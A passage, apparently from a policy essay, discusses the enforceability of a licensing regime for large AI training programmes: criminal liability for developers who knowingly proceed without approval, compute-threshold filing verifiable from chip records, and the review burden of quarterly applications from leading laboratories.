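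A court would probably find the criminal rule clear enough, since it applies only to people who knew that they needed approval and didn't have it. An honest disagreement about whether a programme had an 8% or a 12% chance of success could not lead to a conviction. Dishonest developers could falsely claim such a disagreement, so the law should require all developers to file a notice of every programme that uses more than a certain amount of computing, whatever they expect from it. An inspector can prove from the chips' records that a developer failed to file.

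Five leading laboratories, each applying quarterly, would submit about 20 applications a year. Skilled reviewers could read that many properly, but each decision would determine how fast a very large company could proceed with its research for three months, and the company would contest every refusal.
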